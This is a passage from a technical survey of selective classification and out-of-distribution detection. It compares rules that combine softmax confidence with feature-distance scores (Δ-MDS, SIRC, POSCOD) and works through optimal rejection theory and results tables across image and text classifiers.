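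### Difficult sentences in five languages

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested a hybrid on a noisier task, deciding whether a sentence is simple or complex. They trained a multilingual BERT on graded texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian, and split the data into five parts, using each once as the test set. Their version of HUQ uses only the weighted sum of the two ranks and omits the separate cases for inputs near the training data.

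The hybrid separated right from wrong predictions better than softmax, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.64 in Arabic, 0.73 against 0.70 in English and 0.76 against 0.64 in French. The gap was largest in French, but the softmax AUROC there varied between test sets with a standard deviation of 0.14.

The advantage disappeared at a realistic rejection rate. The table shows the gain in F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the two classes), in points, when the system rejected the 5% of sentences with the highest uncertainty.

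| Language | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| French | 2.07 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| Russian | 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.72 |

Softmax and the hybrid differ by at most 0.12 points, and the standard deviations are between 0.4 and 1.3. The result at 5% rejection depends only on the few most doubtful predictions, so a score can raise AUROC without improving it. In English, rejecting 10% gained 3.18 points with softmax and 3.13 with the hybrid.

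Khallaf and Sharoff also computed the area under the risk-coverage curve, but their results are hard to use because the raw and rescaled areas conflict. In French, softmax has the better raw area (0.91 against 0.95 for the hybrid, where lower is better), but the hybrid has the better rescaled area (0.63 against 0.26 for softmax, where higher is better). Rescaling should almost never change which score does better.

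They then tested the classifier on new material, children's encyclopedia articles and simplified Spanish news, including two languages absent from the training data. The gains from rejecting sentences shrank for all methods. The distance-based scores became unstable and sometimes made the results worse, although a distance score ought to be most useful on unfamiliar material. Monte Carlo dropout held up best, but it took 21 seconds per test set, compared with 5.8 for the hybrid and 1.6 for softmax.

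None of these text results come from systems that write answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues leave large language models to future work. Khallaf and Sharoff chose a small model, arguing that larger generative models don't consistently classify text better. A classifier produces one set of probabilities per input, while a generative model produces one for every word of its answer, so it isn't clear that the classifier results carry over.

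### Distances to right and wrong examples

A plain Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input is, not how likely the classifier is to get it wrong. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) change the distance so that it measures the likelihood of error. They run the classifier on its labelled training images and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

**Δ-MDS** computes class means and a shared covariance separately for inputs the model classified correctly and inputs it misclassified. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean of the misclassified group minus the distance to the nearest mean of the correct group, so inputs that resemble past successes score higher than those that resemble past mistakes.

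**Δ-KNN** does the same with neighbours. Its score is log v − log u, where u is the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among the right examples and v is the same distance for the wrong ones. The logarithms come from comparing densities. A ball around z that just reaches the k-th right neighbour has volume V · u^d, where d is the number of features and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so with N_c right examples, their density at z is roughly k/(N_c · V · u^d). Dividing this by the same expression for the wrong examples and taking the logarithm gives d · (log v − log u) plus a constant. The score therefore ranks inputs by how much more common right predictions are than wrong ones around z. In practice, Heng and Soh average the log distances over the nearest 25 to 50 neighbours.

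They then add a logit score, usually the gap between the two largest logits, to get a combined score of Δ + λ · gap. As with ViM and CORE, adding the terms requires choosing a scale. The easiest way they found to set λ is to make the two terms about the same size. The values they report range from 0.05 to 10,000, depending on the distance and the network.

The main experiments use shifted inputs of known classes, such as a sketch or blurred photograph of a cat for a classifier whose classes include cats. Each input has a correct answer, so the task is to find mistakes under harder conditions. The image classifiers are CLIP, which matches images to written class names; EVA, a large vision transformer; and an ordinary ResNet-50. The language model is DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, averaged over ImageNet and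 its shifted versions for the image classifiers and computed on the shifted test reviews for DistilBERT. Lower is better.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.4 | 5.4 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Logit gap | 5.7 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 11.3 | 5.6 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 9.8 | 5.6 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Δ-MDS | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9 | 4.3 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
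| Δ-MDS and gap | 5.1 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| Δ-KNN and gap | 5.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 13.8 |

Splitting the training images into those the model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies cuts the AURC of the Mahalanobis distance nearly in half on CLIP and the ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50, the plain distance is again about as good as rejecting at random.

The combined scores work best on all three image networks, but most of their improvement over MSP comes from the logit gap. The gap alone accounts for 2.8 of the 3.4 points between MSP and the best combination on CLIP, and 1.3 of 1.6 on EVA. Adding a distance to the gap lowers AURC by 12% on CLIP, 6% on EVA and between 2% and 3% on the ResNet-50. On the reviews, MSP works better than the gap, and adding Δ-MDS to MSP lowers AURC from 13.9 to 13.6. In one test, on sketches, the ResNet-50's plain MSP has a lower AURC (23.4) than its combination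 of Δ-MDS and gap (24.1).

The combinations also helped on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the ResNet-50's AURC fell from 9.7 with MSP to 8.6 with the gap and 8.3 with the gap combined with Δ-MDS. So a distance that depends on past mistakes can improve the detection of new mistakes, which the norm and the residual couldn't do.

Both Δ scores need enough wrong training examples to describe what mistakes look like. On CLIP, combining Δ-KNN with the gap still beat the gap alone with 1% of the labelled images (4.6 against 4.8 on ImageNet), but not with 0.1%. Combining Δ-MDS with the gap was much worse than the gap alone at 1% (10.5), because Δ-MDS has to estimate a mean for every class from a handful of images.

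### Subtracting distances can cancel novelty

Subtracting one distance from another may remove the information that made distances useful for novel inputs. Suppose the toy network misclassified several training lions in striped shadow, with an average z of (2, 2.2, 0), and suppose the right and wrong groups have the same covariance. The ordinary lion is at distance 1 from the nearest right mean and 3.4 from the wrong mean, so its Δ-MDS is 2.4. The new lion in shadow gets 1.0 − 2.8 = −1.8, which correctly marks it as a likely mistake. But the aeroplane, at 900 from the right mean and 902.4 from the wrong one, gets the same 2.4 as the ordinary lion, because its extra sky adds 899 to both distances. Δ-KNN has a similar problem. When an input is far from everything, u and v are nearly equal, so the score is close to 0 however far away the input is. Real covariances differ between the two groups,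 so the cancellation is only partial.

Heng and Soh ran a smaller test with novel classes, and their scores again performed best. On EVA, comparing the AURC (times 100) with and without the iNaturalist images shows how much of this advantage comes from the novel images.

| Score | ImageNet alone | With iNaturalist | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 3.3 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Logit gap | 2.3 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
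| Mahalanobis | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Δ-MDS | 2.6 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Δ-MDS and gap | 2.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

Adding novel images raises the AURC of the plain Mahalanobis distance least, but Δ-MDS still ends up ahead because it does much better on ImageNet's own mistakes. This comparison is rough, since AURC doesn't split neatly into a part for mistakes and a part for novel inputs, but it fits the cancellation argument. Averaged over the four novel sets, adding the logit gap to Δ-MDS did not help on EVA (5.75 against 5.70). On CLIP, adding the gap to Δ-KNN still helped, from 9.1 to 8.3.

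### Is a sum of optimal scores optimal?

Heng and Soh justify the sum with a lemma. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best score for separating right from wrong predictions is the density of right predictions at an input divided by the density of wrong ones, or any increasing function of that ratio. By Heng and Soh's lemma, if s₁ and s₂ are each optimal for their own pair of densities, then s₁ + λs₂ ranks inputs by the first ratio times the second ratio raised to the power λ. The sum is therefore optimal if the ratio of the true densities has that product form.

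If both scores are optimal for the same classifier on the same inputs, they are increasing functions of the same ratio and rank all inputs identically. Adding them with a positive weight λ then doesn't change the ranking. So if the sum does better than either score alone, at least one of them wasn't optimal, and the lemma doesn't apply.

The proof also replaces each score with the logarithm of its ratio because this keeps the order of the inputs under each score alone, but it can change their order under the sum. Suppose right and wrong predictions are equally common, so that a ratio of 99 corresponds to a calibrated MSP of 0.99 and a ratio of 4 to an MSP of 0.80. One input has ratios of 99 and 1, and another has 4 and 10. Adding the logarithms gives 4.6 and 3.7, which ranks the first input higher. Adding MSP to the logarithm of the second ratio gives 0.99 and 3.1, which ranks the second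 input higher. The lemma therefore holds for sums of log ratios, which the logit gap and the Δ scores approximate, but not for sums of increasing functions of the ratios in general.

Combining the two scores is more useful when they use different information. Even then, the joint likelihood ratio is the product of the separate ratios only if the scores are independent among right predictions and also among wrong ones. If each score has a ratio of 4, the joint ratio is 16 when they are independent. If the second score repeats the first, the joint ratio is still 4, and adding the scores counts the same evidence twice.

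The best weight for each score depends on how much the two overlap. Suppose both scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, right predictions average 2 higher than wrong ones on the first score and 1 higher on the second, and the scores have a correlation ρ within each group. The best weighted sum then gives the first and second scores weights proportional to 2 − ρ and 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0, the second score gets half the weight of the first. At ρ = 0.5 it gets none, even though it separates right from wrong predictions reasonably well by itself, and above 0.5 its best weight is negative. A weighted sum can be the right rule under these assumptions, but only if λ depends on the overlap. Choosing λ to balance the sizes of the two terms ignores that overlap.

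Heng and Soh use their assumptions to clarify the theory and don't claim that these hold in practice. Their experiments on CLIP suggest that overlap between scores limits the gain from combining them. Adding MSP to the logit gap, two scores computed from the same logits, barely lowered the AURC (from 5.67 to 5.61). Adding Δ-MDS to Δ-KNN, two distances in the same feature space, raised it from 5.89 to 6.16. Only the pair that combined a distance with the logit gap clearly improved on both of its component scores.

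## What shape should the combined rule have?

Adding two scores, multiplying them, switching between their ranks and combining them with SIRC's sigmoid each produce a boundary of a different shape. Researchers mostly chose these shapes by judgement and experiment. All of these rules can be compared with the one that would be best if the system knew exactly how common each kind of input was and how often the classifier got it wrong.

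### The best rule for known distributions

For an input x, let r be the chance that the classifier gives the wrong class if x comes from the training distribution. MSP is an estimate of 1 − r. Let g be the density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), so g = 4 if inputs like x are four times as common among novel inputs as among in-distribution ones. Let k be the odds that an input is novel, so k = 0.25 when the system receives one novel input for every four in-distribution ones.

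For each in-distribution input like x, the system receives kg novel inputs like x. The chance that x is in-distribution is therefore 1/(1 + kg), and the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − r)/(1 + kg)

To get as many correct answers as possible from a given number of accepted inputs, the system should accept the inputs with the highest chance. Requiring a chance of at least t and rearranging gives

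r + tkg ≤ 1 − t

This boundary is a straight line when r is plotted against g. For k = 0.25 and t = 0.6, it runs from r = 0.4 at g = 0 to r = 0 at g = 2.67.

Narasimhan and colleagues describe the optimal rule as an MSP threshold that varies from input to input. In the example, an input with g = 0 needs an MSP of at least 0.60 to be accepted, one with g = 1 needs 0.75, and one with g = 2 needs 0.90. Above g = 2.67, the threshold exceeds 1, so the rule rejects every input.

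A fixed MSP threshold ignores g, and the error can be large even for novel inputs that resemble the training classes. Suppose a picture is a lion with probability 0.30, a tiger with 0.05 and a leopard with 0.65. A network trained perfectly on only lions and tigers rescales those two probabilities to sum to 1, so its MSP is 0.30/0.35 = 0.86. For another picture, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the MSP is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. MSP ranks the first picture higher, although "lion" is only half as likely to be right for it. Narasimhan and colleagues construct a case where all known classes are equally likely for every input, so MSP is the same for all inputs and can't separate novel ones from the rest.

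### Costs and constraints set the slope

The calculation above treats all wrong answers as equally bad and limits the total number of accepted inputs. Other goals change the slope of the line but not its shape. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved this for a system that must accept at least a share T of in-distribution inputs. The system should minimise

(1 − α) · (error rate among accepted in-distribution inputs) + α · (share of novel inputs accepted)

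where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much novel inputs matter. According to their theorem, the system should reject the inputs with the highest values of

r + (αT/(1 − α)) · g

In the proof, accepting an input like x uses p_in of the quota T and adds ((1 − α)/T) · r · p_in + α · p_out to the objective. The objective is smallest when the quota is filled starting with the inputs that add least per unit of quota. Dividing the added amount by p_in gives ((1 − α)/T) · r + αg, and multiplying by T/(1 − α) gives the score. The theorem holds for any fixed classifier, as long as r is its true chance of error. If many inputs lie exactly on the boundary, the system may have to accept some of them at random to meet the quota.

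Narasimhan and colleagues reached the same shape independently. They put a cost c_in on rejecting an in-distribution input and a cost c_out on accepting a novel one, and the best rule rejects x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · r + c_out · g > c_in

When c_out = 0, the combined rule is a fixed threshold on r, known as Chow's rule after a 1970 paper. When c_in + c_out = 1, it is a threshold on g alone, which is the best pure novelty detector.

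Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, had already found the same kind of score for three formulations of the problem. The first assigns a penalty ε₁ to rejecting an in-distribution input, ε₂ to accepting a novel one and ε₃ to rejecting a novel one. Another limits the share of novel inputs that are accepted, and the third limits the share of accepted inputs that are novel. The table shows the weight c in the score r + cg for four versions of the problem.

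| What the operator specifies | Weight c |
|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable chance t of a correct answer | tk |
| Costs ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ (Franc and colleagues, 2023) | (ε₂ − ε₃) · k |
| Costs c_in and c_out (Narasimhan and colleagues) | c_out/(1 − c_in − c_out) |
| Quota T and relative cost α (Franc and colleagues, 2024) | αT/(1 − α) |

The last version doesn't involve k, which Franc and colleagues count as an advantage because operators rarely know how many novel inputs to expect. But the operator still has to choose α, and that choice implies an assumption about k. With α = 0.5 and T = 0.95, the weight is 0.95. If every wrong answer is equally bad, that weight is right only when novel inputs are about as common as in-distribution ones. In a system that receives one novel input in a thousand, it would reject far too many good predictions.

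### Where SIRC leaves the line

With MSP as the primary score, SIRC's shortfall, 1 − MSP, is an estimate of r. Writing g′ for exp(−b[S₂ − a]), SIRC rejects inputs with a high value of

r(1 + g′) = r + r · g′

The optimal score is r + c · g. In SIRC, r multiplies the novelty term, so evidence of novelty counts for little when the softmax output is very confident. Franc et al. and Narasimhan et al. both point out that the optimal rule doesn't have this form.

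Suppose g′ were exactly kg, the true odds that an input like x is novel. An input with an MSP of 0.999999 and odds of 10,000 to one of being novel has about one chance in 10,000 of being answered correctly. But r is one in a million, so r(1 + g′) is about 0.01. SIRC would rank this input above one with an MSP of 0.95 and no sign of novelty, for which r(1 + g′) is 0.05.

With SIRC's default constants, an input with an MSP of 0.999999 ranks as low as an ordinary input with an MSP of 0.95 only if its secondary score is almost 14 standard deviations below the mean. Under the optimal rule with k = 0.25, the first input ranks below an input with an MSP of 0.95 and g = 0 if its own g exceeds 0.21.

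### A residual is not a density ratio

The straight line is optimal for the true r and g, which an operator does not have. The feature norm and the residual may rise or fall with novelty, but their values need not be proportional to a density ratio.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested a plug-in rule that uses the MSP in place of 1 − r and the inverse of a feature score in place of g. They prove that its loss exceeds the optimal rule's by at most four times the average error in the two estimates, so the bound is weak when the estimates are poor. The next table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Half of the test inputs are novel, and accepting one is penalized three times as heavily as accepting a wrong prediction.

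| Novel images | MSP | SIRC, norm | Plug-in, norm | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.257 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Tissue slides | 0.218 | 0.220 | 0.283 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
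| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The plug-in rule is worse than MSP on all eight sets when it uses the norm. With the residual, it is better than SIRC on five sets and worse than MSP on the other three. SIRC with the residual is never noticeably worse than MSP, and its average over the eight sets (0.209) is almost the same as the plug-in rule's (0.208). But on a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, the plug-in rule beat SIRC on all five novel sets in the main comparison when both used the same feature score.

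Franc and colleagues saw a larger failure on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and five sets of novel images. They measured the cost in their theorem with α = 0.5, averaged over all values of T. MSP averaged 12.7% over the five sets. Adding the residual to 1 − MSP with the theorem's weight raised this to 18.8%, and adding the norm instead raised it to 33.6%. SIRC got 12.1% with the residual and 12.6% with the norm. The theorem's weight is correct only for a density ratio, and a raw residual has arbitrary units.

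Tuning the constants on the test images nearly removed the difference between the line and SIRC. The search covered 1,603 weights for the line and 1,681 pairs of a and b for SIRC. With the residual, the best line averaged 11.3 and the best SIRC 11.1. So for a raw feature score, the shape of the rule matters less than a sensible scale, which SIRC gets from in-distribution data. Operators can't do this tuning because they don't have the novel test images.

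Multiplying by r also limits the harm a poor novelty score can do in SIRC. For an in-distribution image with an MSP of 0.95 and a secondary score one standard deviation below average, the default constants give a g′ of 0.135, compared with 0.050 for an average image. The sum r + g′ would penalise the image as much as a drop in MSP to 0.865, whereas SIRC penalises it only as much as a drop to 0.946. About one in six in-distribution images have secondary scores at least this far below average, so the sum would disrupt the ranking of the classifier's mistakes.

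The two rules also respond differently to errors in r. If a network is overconfident and r is half the true chance of error for every input, all SIRC scores halve and their ranking doesn't change. The straight line, however, gives novelty twice the weight it should have.

SIRC's shape is optimal under certain conditions. Novel inputs tend to have a lower MSP, so MSP is also evidence about the density ratio g. Suppose MSP and S₂ are independent among in-distribution inputs and among novel ones. Then g is the product of a function of r and a function of S₂. If the function of r is proportional to r, the optimal score r + cg becomes r(1 + h(S₂)) for some function h. If S₂ is also normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, h is an exponential, as in SIRC.

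These conditions are hard to meet. Between an MSP of 0.99 and one of 0.999999, r falls by a factor of 10,000, so novel inputs would have to become 10,000 times rarer relative to in-distribution ones. That is unlikely for images such as random noise, on which softmax is often confident. But the derivation shows that the theorems leave open the case where S₂ carries only part of the evidence, as a residual does. They compare SIRC with the line when S₂ is already the full density ratio.

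### What in-distribution data can't teach

Franc and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can find the true g from the training data. Their theorem uses the standard notion of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A problem is learnable in this sense if some method, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible result with as high a probability as desired, whatever the distributions are. Rejecting both mistakes and novel inputs is not learnable from in-distribution examples alone, unless the method has only one selection rule to choose from. The proof builds on an earlier result by Fang and colleagues for novelty detection.

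Suppose a classifier is always right on in-distribution images, of which 80% are plain, 10% dark and 10% blurry, and it must accept 90% of these images. If all novel images are dark, the best rule rejects dark images and accepts no novel ones. If all novel images are blurry, the best rule rejects blurry images instead. The training data look the same in both cases, so the learner must choose one rule for both. To accept 90% of in-distribution images, that rule's acceptance rates for dark and blurry images must add up to at least 100%. The rule therefore accepts at least half of the novel images in one of the two cases, however many training images the learner has.

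Franc and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for an efficient method that uses only in-distribution data and assumes nothing about the distributions. Their conclusion concerns guarantees that cover every possible kind of novel input, including ones chosen to defeat the method. Rules like SIRC can still improve on MSP for the novel inputs that a system actually meets, wherever their assumptions about these inputs hold. The theorem applies equally to a linear rule that uses the same feature scores, so it gives no reason to prefer that rule to SIRC when only in-distribution data are available. It also doesn't rule out learning r, which depends only on in-distribution inputs.

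### POSCOD learns the ratio from deployment data

One way around the theorem is to collect information about novel inputs. Franc and colleagues propose a five-step method, POSCOD, that uses unlabelled inputs recorded while the classifier is in use. These include both in-distribution and novel inputs, and nobody has to identify which are which.

1. Train the classifier as usual and use 1 − MSP as the estimate of r.
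2. Record the inputs that the deployed classifier receives.
3. Train a second classifier with a single output, which starts from the same features and learns to tell the recorded inputs from the training inputs.
4. Convert its output into an estimate of g.
5. Rank inputs by r + (αT/(1 − α)) · g and set the threshold on in-distribution data so that the system accepts a share T of them.

The fourth step needs a correction because the recorded inputs are a mixture. Suppose there are as many recorded inputs as training inputs, and a share π of the recorded ones is novel. The odds that an input like x is a recorded one are then

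(1 − π) + πg

Even an input that could never be novel has odds of 1 − π, since many recorded inputs are ordinary. In standard logistic regression, the odds are an exponential function of the features and can fall toward zero. POSCOD adds a constant to the exponential and fits it along with the other parameters. When the two classes have equal numbers of inputs, the fitted constant estimates 1 − π, so subtracting it from 1 estimates π, the share of recorded inputs that are novel. If the constant is 0.5 and an input's odds are 2.5, then g = (2.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 4.

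The formula is exact if the features of both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, but the method can still work if the formula is only a good approximation. The method also requires that the novel distribution not contain the in-distribution one as a component, because otherwise the data wouldn't determine π. The share of novel inputs can change after training because the weight in step 5 doesn't depend on it.

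The next table gives the results on ImageNet, with half of the recorded images novel and α = 0.5. The measure is again the theorem's cost in percent, averaged over all values of T. SSB-Hard contains 980 ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000. NINCO contains mostly species chosen to be hard to tell from the training classes, such as a marbled newt for a classifier trained on the common newt.

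| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.43 | 13.50 | 9.27 | 12.26 | 11.05 |
| SIRC, residual | 17.50 | 13.43 | 9.20 | 9.54 | 10.62 |
| Learned ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| SIRC, learned ratio | 14.28 | 12.67 | 8.03 | 10.51 | 9.75 |
| Line, learned ratio (POSCOD) | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

POSCOD has about half the cost of SIRC on every set, even when SIRC uses the same learned ratio. The ratio alone is worse than MSP on four of the five sets because it doesn't account for the classifier's own mistakes.

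Some of SIRC's deficit comes from its default constants, which suit a score that varies evenly around its mean, but a density ratio is usually close to zero for most in-distribution inputs and very large for a few. Tuning both rules on the test images cut the average gap between them from 5.3 points to 3.3. When Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from only novel images instead of a mixture, tuning cut the gap from 3.9 points to 1.0, and SIRC was slightly ahead on NINCO. The linear rule keeps its advantage when the ratio is good, consistent with the theorem, but the advantage from its shape is smaller than the gap in the table.

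For each ImageNet test, Franc and colleagues trained the ratio on half of the novel dataset and evaluated it on the other half. POSCOD had therefore learned from thousands of iNaturalist images before rejecting others, whereas SIRC with the residual had seen none. Comparing the line with SIRC is fair when both use the same learned ratio, but comparing it with SIRC with the residual mostly shows how much it helps to know in advance what the novel inputs look like.

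The advantage also depends on α. The line's weight changes with α, but SIRC's ranking doesn't. At α = 0.9, POSCOD scored 10.0 on SSB-Hard and SIRC scored 20.1. At α = 0.1, where mistakes on in-distribution images dominate, both scored 8.4 on SSB-Hard, and SIRC was slightly better on NINCO (8.1 against 8.3).

A poor estimate of the ratio can make the line worse than using no ratio. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 images as the novel inputs, POSCOD had a cost of 8.9, compared with 6.7 for plain MSP and 6.0 for SIRC with the same learned ratio. Tuning the line's weight on the test images would have reduced its cost to 5.1. The learned ratio was informative, but its scale was wrong, and the line depends on that scale. POSCOD did better than SIRC on four of the other five novel sets and matched it on the fifth.

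The ratio is harder to learn when few of the recorded inputs are novel. When the share of novel inputs was 10% instead of 50%, the cost on SSB-Hard rose from 5.9 to 17.2, almost as high as MSP's, but on iNaturalist it rose only from 4.1 to 4.5. Franc and colleagues label these figures as practically usable, but those for the 50% share are identical to their results with weights tuned on the test images, so the real costs may be higher. They expect the method to fail when hardly any recorded inputs are novel.

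Narasimhan and colleagues tested the case that matters most for deployment, where the novel inputs change after the system has learned the ratio. They also learned it from unlabelled recorded inputs, and corrected for the mixture with a small sample of inputs known to be in-distribution. On CIFAR-100, when the novel images in the recorded data were random web images, their learned rule had an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.289 on photographs of house numbers, against 0.307 for MSP. The plug-in rule with the plain residual, which had seen no novel images, did better, at 0.205. On resized LSUN scenes the learned rule did better than the residual, with 0.187 against 0.321. When the recorded data contained house numbers, the learned rule improved from 0.289 to 0.221 on them, even though only 10% of the recorded images were novel.

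## When does blending cost misclassification detection?

Every rule described so far ranks inputs partly by a feature score, which can make the rule worse at separating the classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions. How much worse depends mainly on the weight the rule gives the feature score on ordinary inputs. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many novel inputs the system receives.

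### Why the weight matters

The earlier calculation for adding an uninformative score to MSP extends to any weight w. Suppose again that the two scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that MSP averages d higher on correct predictions than on misclassified ones. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, the AUROC of the sum on mistakes is

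Φ(d / √(2(1 + w²)))

The table starts from the AUROCs of MSP on the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200. The novel column is based on the assumption that the secondary score is one standard deviation lower on novel inputs.

| Weight w | Correct against misclassified | Correct against novel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| 0.1 | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| 0.25 | 89.7% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 87.8% | 93.9% |
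| 1 | 82.2% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 89.4% |

When the weight w on the secondary score is small, the loss in misclassification detection grows with w² and the gain in novelty detection grows with w, so adding a little of the secondary score improves novelty detection with almost no loss in misclassification detection. Above a weight of about 0.5, the noise starts to hurt novelty detection too.

SIRC gives the secondary score a small weight in the range where nearly all in-distribution inputs lie, and a larger weight below that range, where the score is more useful. In the logarithmic form of the rule, a change of one standard deviation in the secondary score moves the combined score by about 0.05 near the average, by 0.5 at three standard deviations below it, and by almost 1 further down. A sum such as ViM applies the same weight everywhere.

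### The break-even share of novel inputs

Let q be the share of novel inputs in the stream and e the classifier's error rate on in-distribution inputs. If a score accepts a share m of the misclassified inputs and a share n of the novel ones, the number of wrong answers it lets through, per input received, is

(1 − q) · e · m + q · n

Suppose an operator replaces MSP with a combined score that raises m by Δm and lowers n by Δn. The two scores let through equally many wrong answers when

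q/(1 − q) = e · Δm/Δn

On the ResNet-50, e is 19.0%. In Xia and Bouganis's results, at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, ViM accepts 26.0 percentage points more of the mistakes than MSP but 5.65 points fewer of the novel images. The right-hand side is then 0.190 × 0.260/0.0565 = 0.875, so q is 47%. SIRC with entropy and the residual accepts 1.9 points more of the mistakes than MSP but 12.9 points fewer of the novel images, so the right-hand side is 0.028 and q is just under 3%.

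The next table counts the wrong answers that each score accepts per 1,000 inputs.

| Novel inputs per 1,000 | MSP | ViM | SIRC, entropy and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 | 151 | 104 |
| 50 | 115 | 159 | 112 |
| 100 | 130 | 169 | 121 |
| 500 | 256 | 253 | 193 |

When 100 of 1,000 inputs are novel, ViM rejects about six more of them than MSP does, but it accepts about 44 more of the classifier's mistakes.

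The calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad, that the operator wants to keep 95% of correct predictions, and that the novel inputs resemble an even mixture of the ten test sets. It also assumes that in-distribution inputs resemble the test images, so e and m don't change in use.

If accepting a novel input is r times as bad as accepting a misclassified one, the break-even odds q/(1 − q) are divided by r. With r = 3, ViM breaks even at 23% novel inputs and SIRC at 0.9%. With r = 1/3, they break even at 72% and 8%.

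The break-even share also depends on the network. The table, calculated from the same source, gives this share for five scores that could replace MSP. "Never" means the score accepts both more novel images and more mistakes than MSP.

| Score replacing MSP | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 47% | never | never |
| Energy | 28% | 39% | 55% |
| Entropy | 7% | 15% | 4% |
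| SIRC, entropy and residual | 3% | 10% | 3% |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 0% | 0% | 1% |

On the first two networks, SIRC with MSP and the residual accepts very slightly fewer mistakes than MSP, so it does better even when there are no novel inputs. Most of the break-even share for the entropy version therefore comes from entropy rather than blending.

The figures for SIRC are less certain than those for ViM because the differences are small. SIRC with entropy and the residual accepts 1.9 points more of the ResNet-50's mistakes than MSP does, but two standard deviations of its rate across the five training runs are 3.2 points. ViM's 26-point loss is far outside that variation. If SIRC's true difference from MSP were 5 points, the break-even share would be 7%.

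### Varying the mixture and the costs

Xia and Bouganis varied α, the share of in-distribution inputs, while holding β, the relative penalty for accepting a misclassified one, at 0.5. They also varied β while holding α at 0.5. They drew the novel images from all the sets pooled, and then separately from a "close" group (similar ImageNet classes, Caltech objects, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist) and a "far" group (textures, satellite images, colonoscopy frames, tissue slides and noise).

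SIRC with entropy and the residual beat MSP for both groups of novel images, both on selective risk at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions and on the area under the curve of risk against the share of correct predictions accepted. The exceptions were settings where α or β was close to 1 and misclassified inputs dominated the risk. Like energy, ViM won clearly at low α on the far group and lost at every setting on the close group. SIRC's advantage held on all three architectures.

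Part of MSP's advantage at high β comes from the definition of selective risk, which divides the total loss by the number of accepted inputs. For 1,000 inputs on the ResNet-50, half of them novel, MSP accepts 641 inputs, including about 50 mistakes, and SIRC with entropy and the residual accepts 578, including about 51. At β = 1, accepted novel inputs add no loss but still enlarge the denominator. The risk is therefore 7.7% for MSP and 8.9% for SIRC, although they differ by only about two mistakes before rounding.

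The point at which MSP overtakes SIRC therefore depends on the measure. With half the inputs novel, MSP has the lower selective risk once β exceeds about 0.87, but the lower total loss only once β exceeds 0.97. Total loss seems the better guide for an operator who incurs a loss for each wrong answer, since rejecting more novel inputs can't increase it.

### Novel classes close to the known ones

The next table repeats the break-even calculation for the ResNet-50 with one novel set at a time.

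| Novel images | ViM | SIRC, entropy and residual |
|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | never | 31% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | never | 7% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | never | 5% |
| ImageNet-O | 27% | 4% |
| Textures | 15% | 2% |
| Random noise | 8% | 0.7% |

On five of the ten sets, including Caltech objects and colonoscopy frames, ViM does not break even at any share of novel inputs. An operator who expects noise from broken cameras could reasonably use it when one input in ten is novel. It would not be justified at any share for a system that identifies animal species and whose novel inputs are mostly unfamiliar species.

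Blending helps little when the novel classes are close to the known ones, because their features are similar. Even SIRC's 31% reflects a gain over MSP of less than one point, and entropy accounts for all of it. If an operator mainly expects close classes, plain MSP is the sensible choice unless novel inputs are very common.

### A secondary score that points the wrong way

The noise calculation assumes that the secondary score has the same average for correct and misclassified inputs. The feature norm breaks this assumption on some architectures. The table compares the feature norm on the three ImageNet-200 networks, in percent.

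| | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
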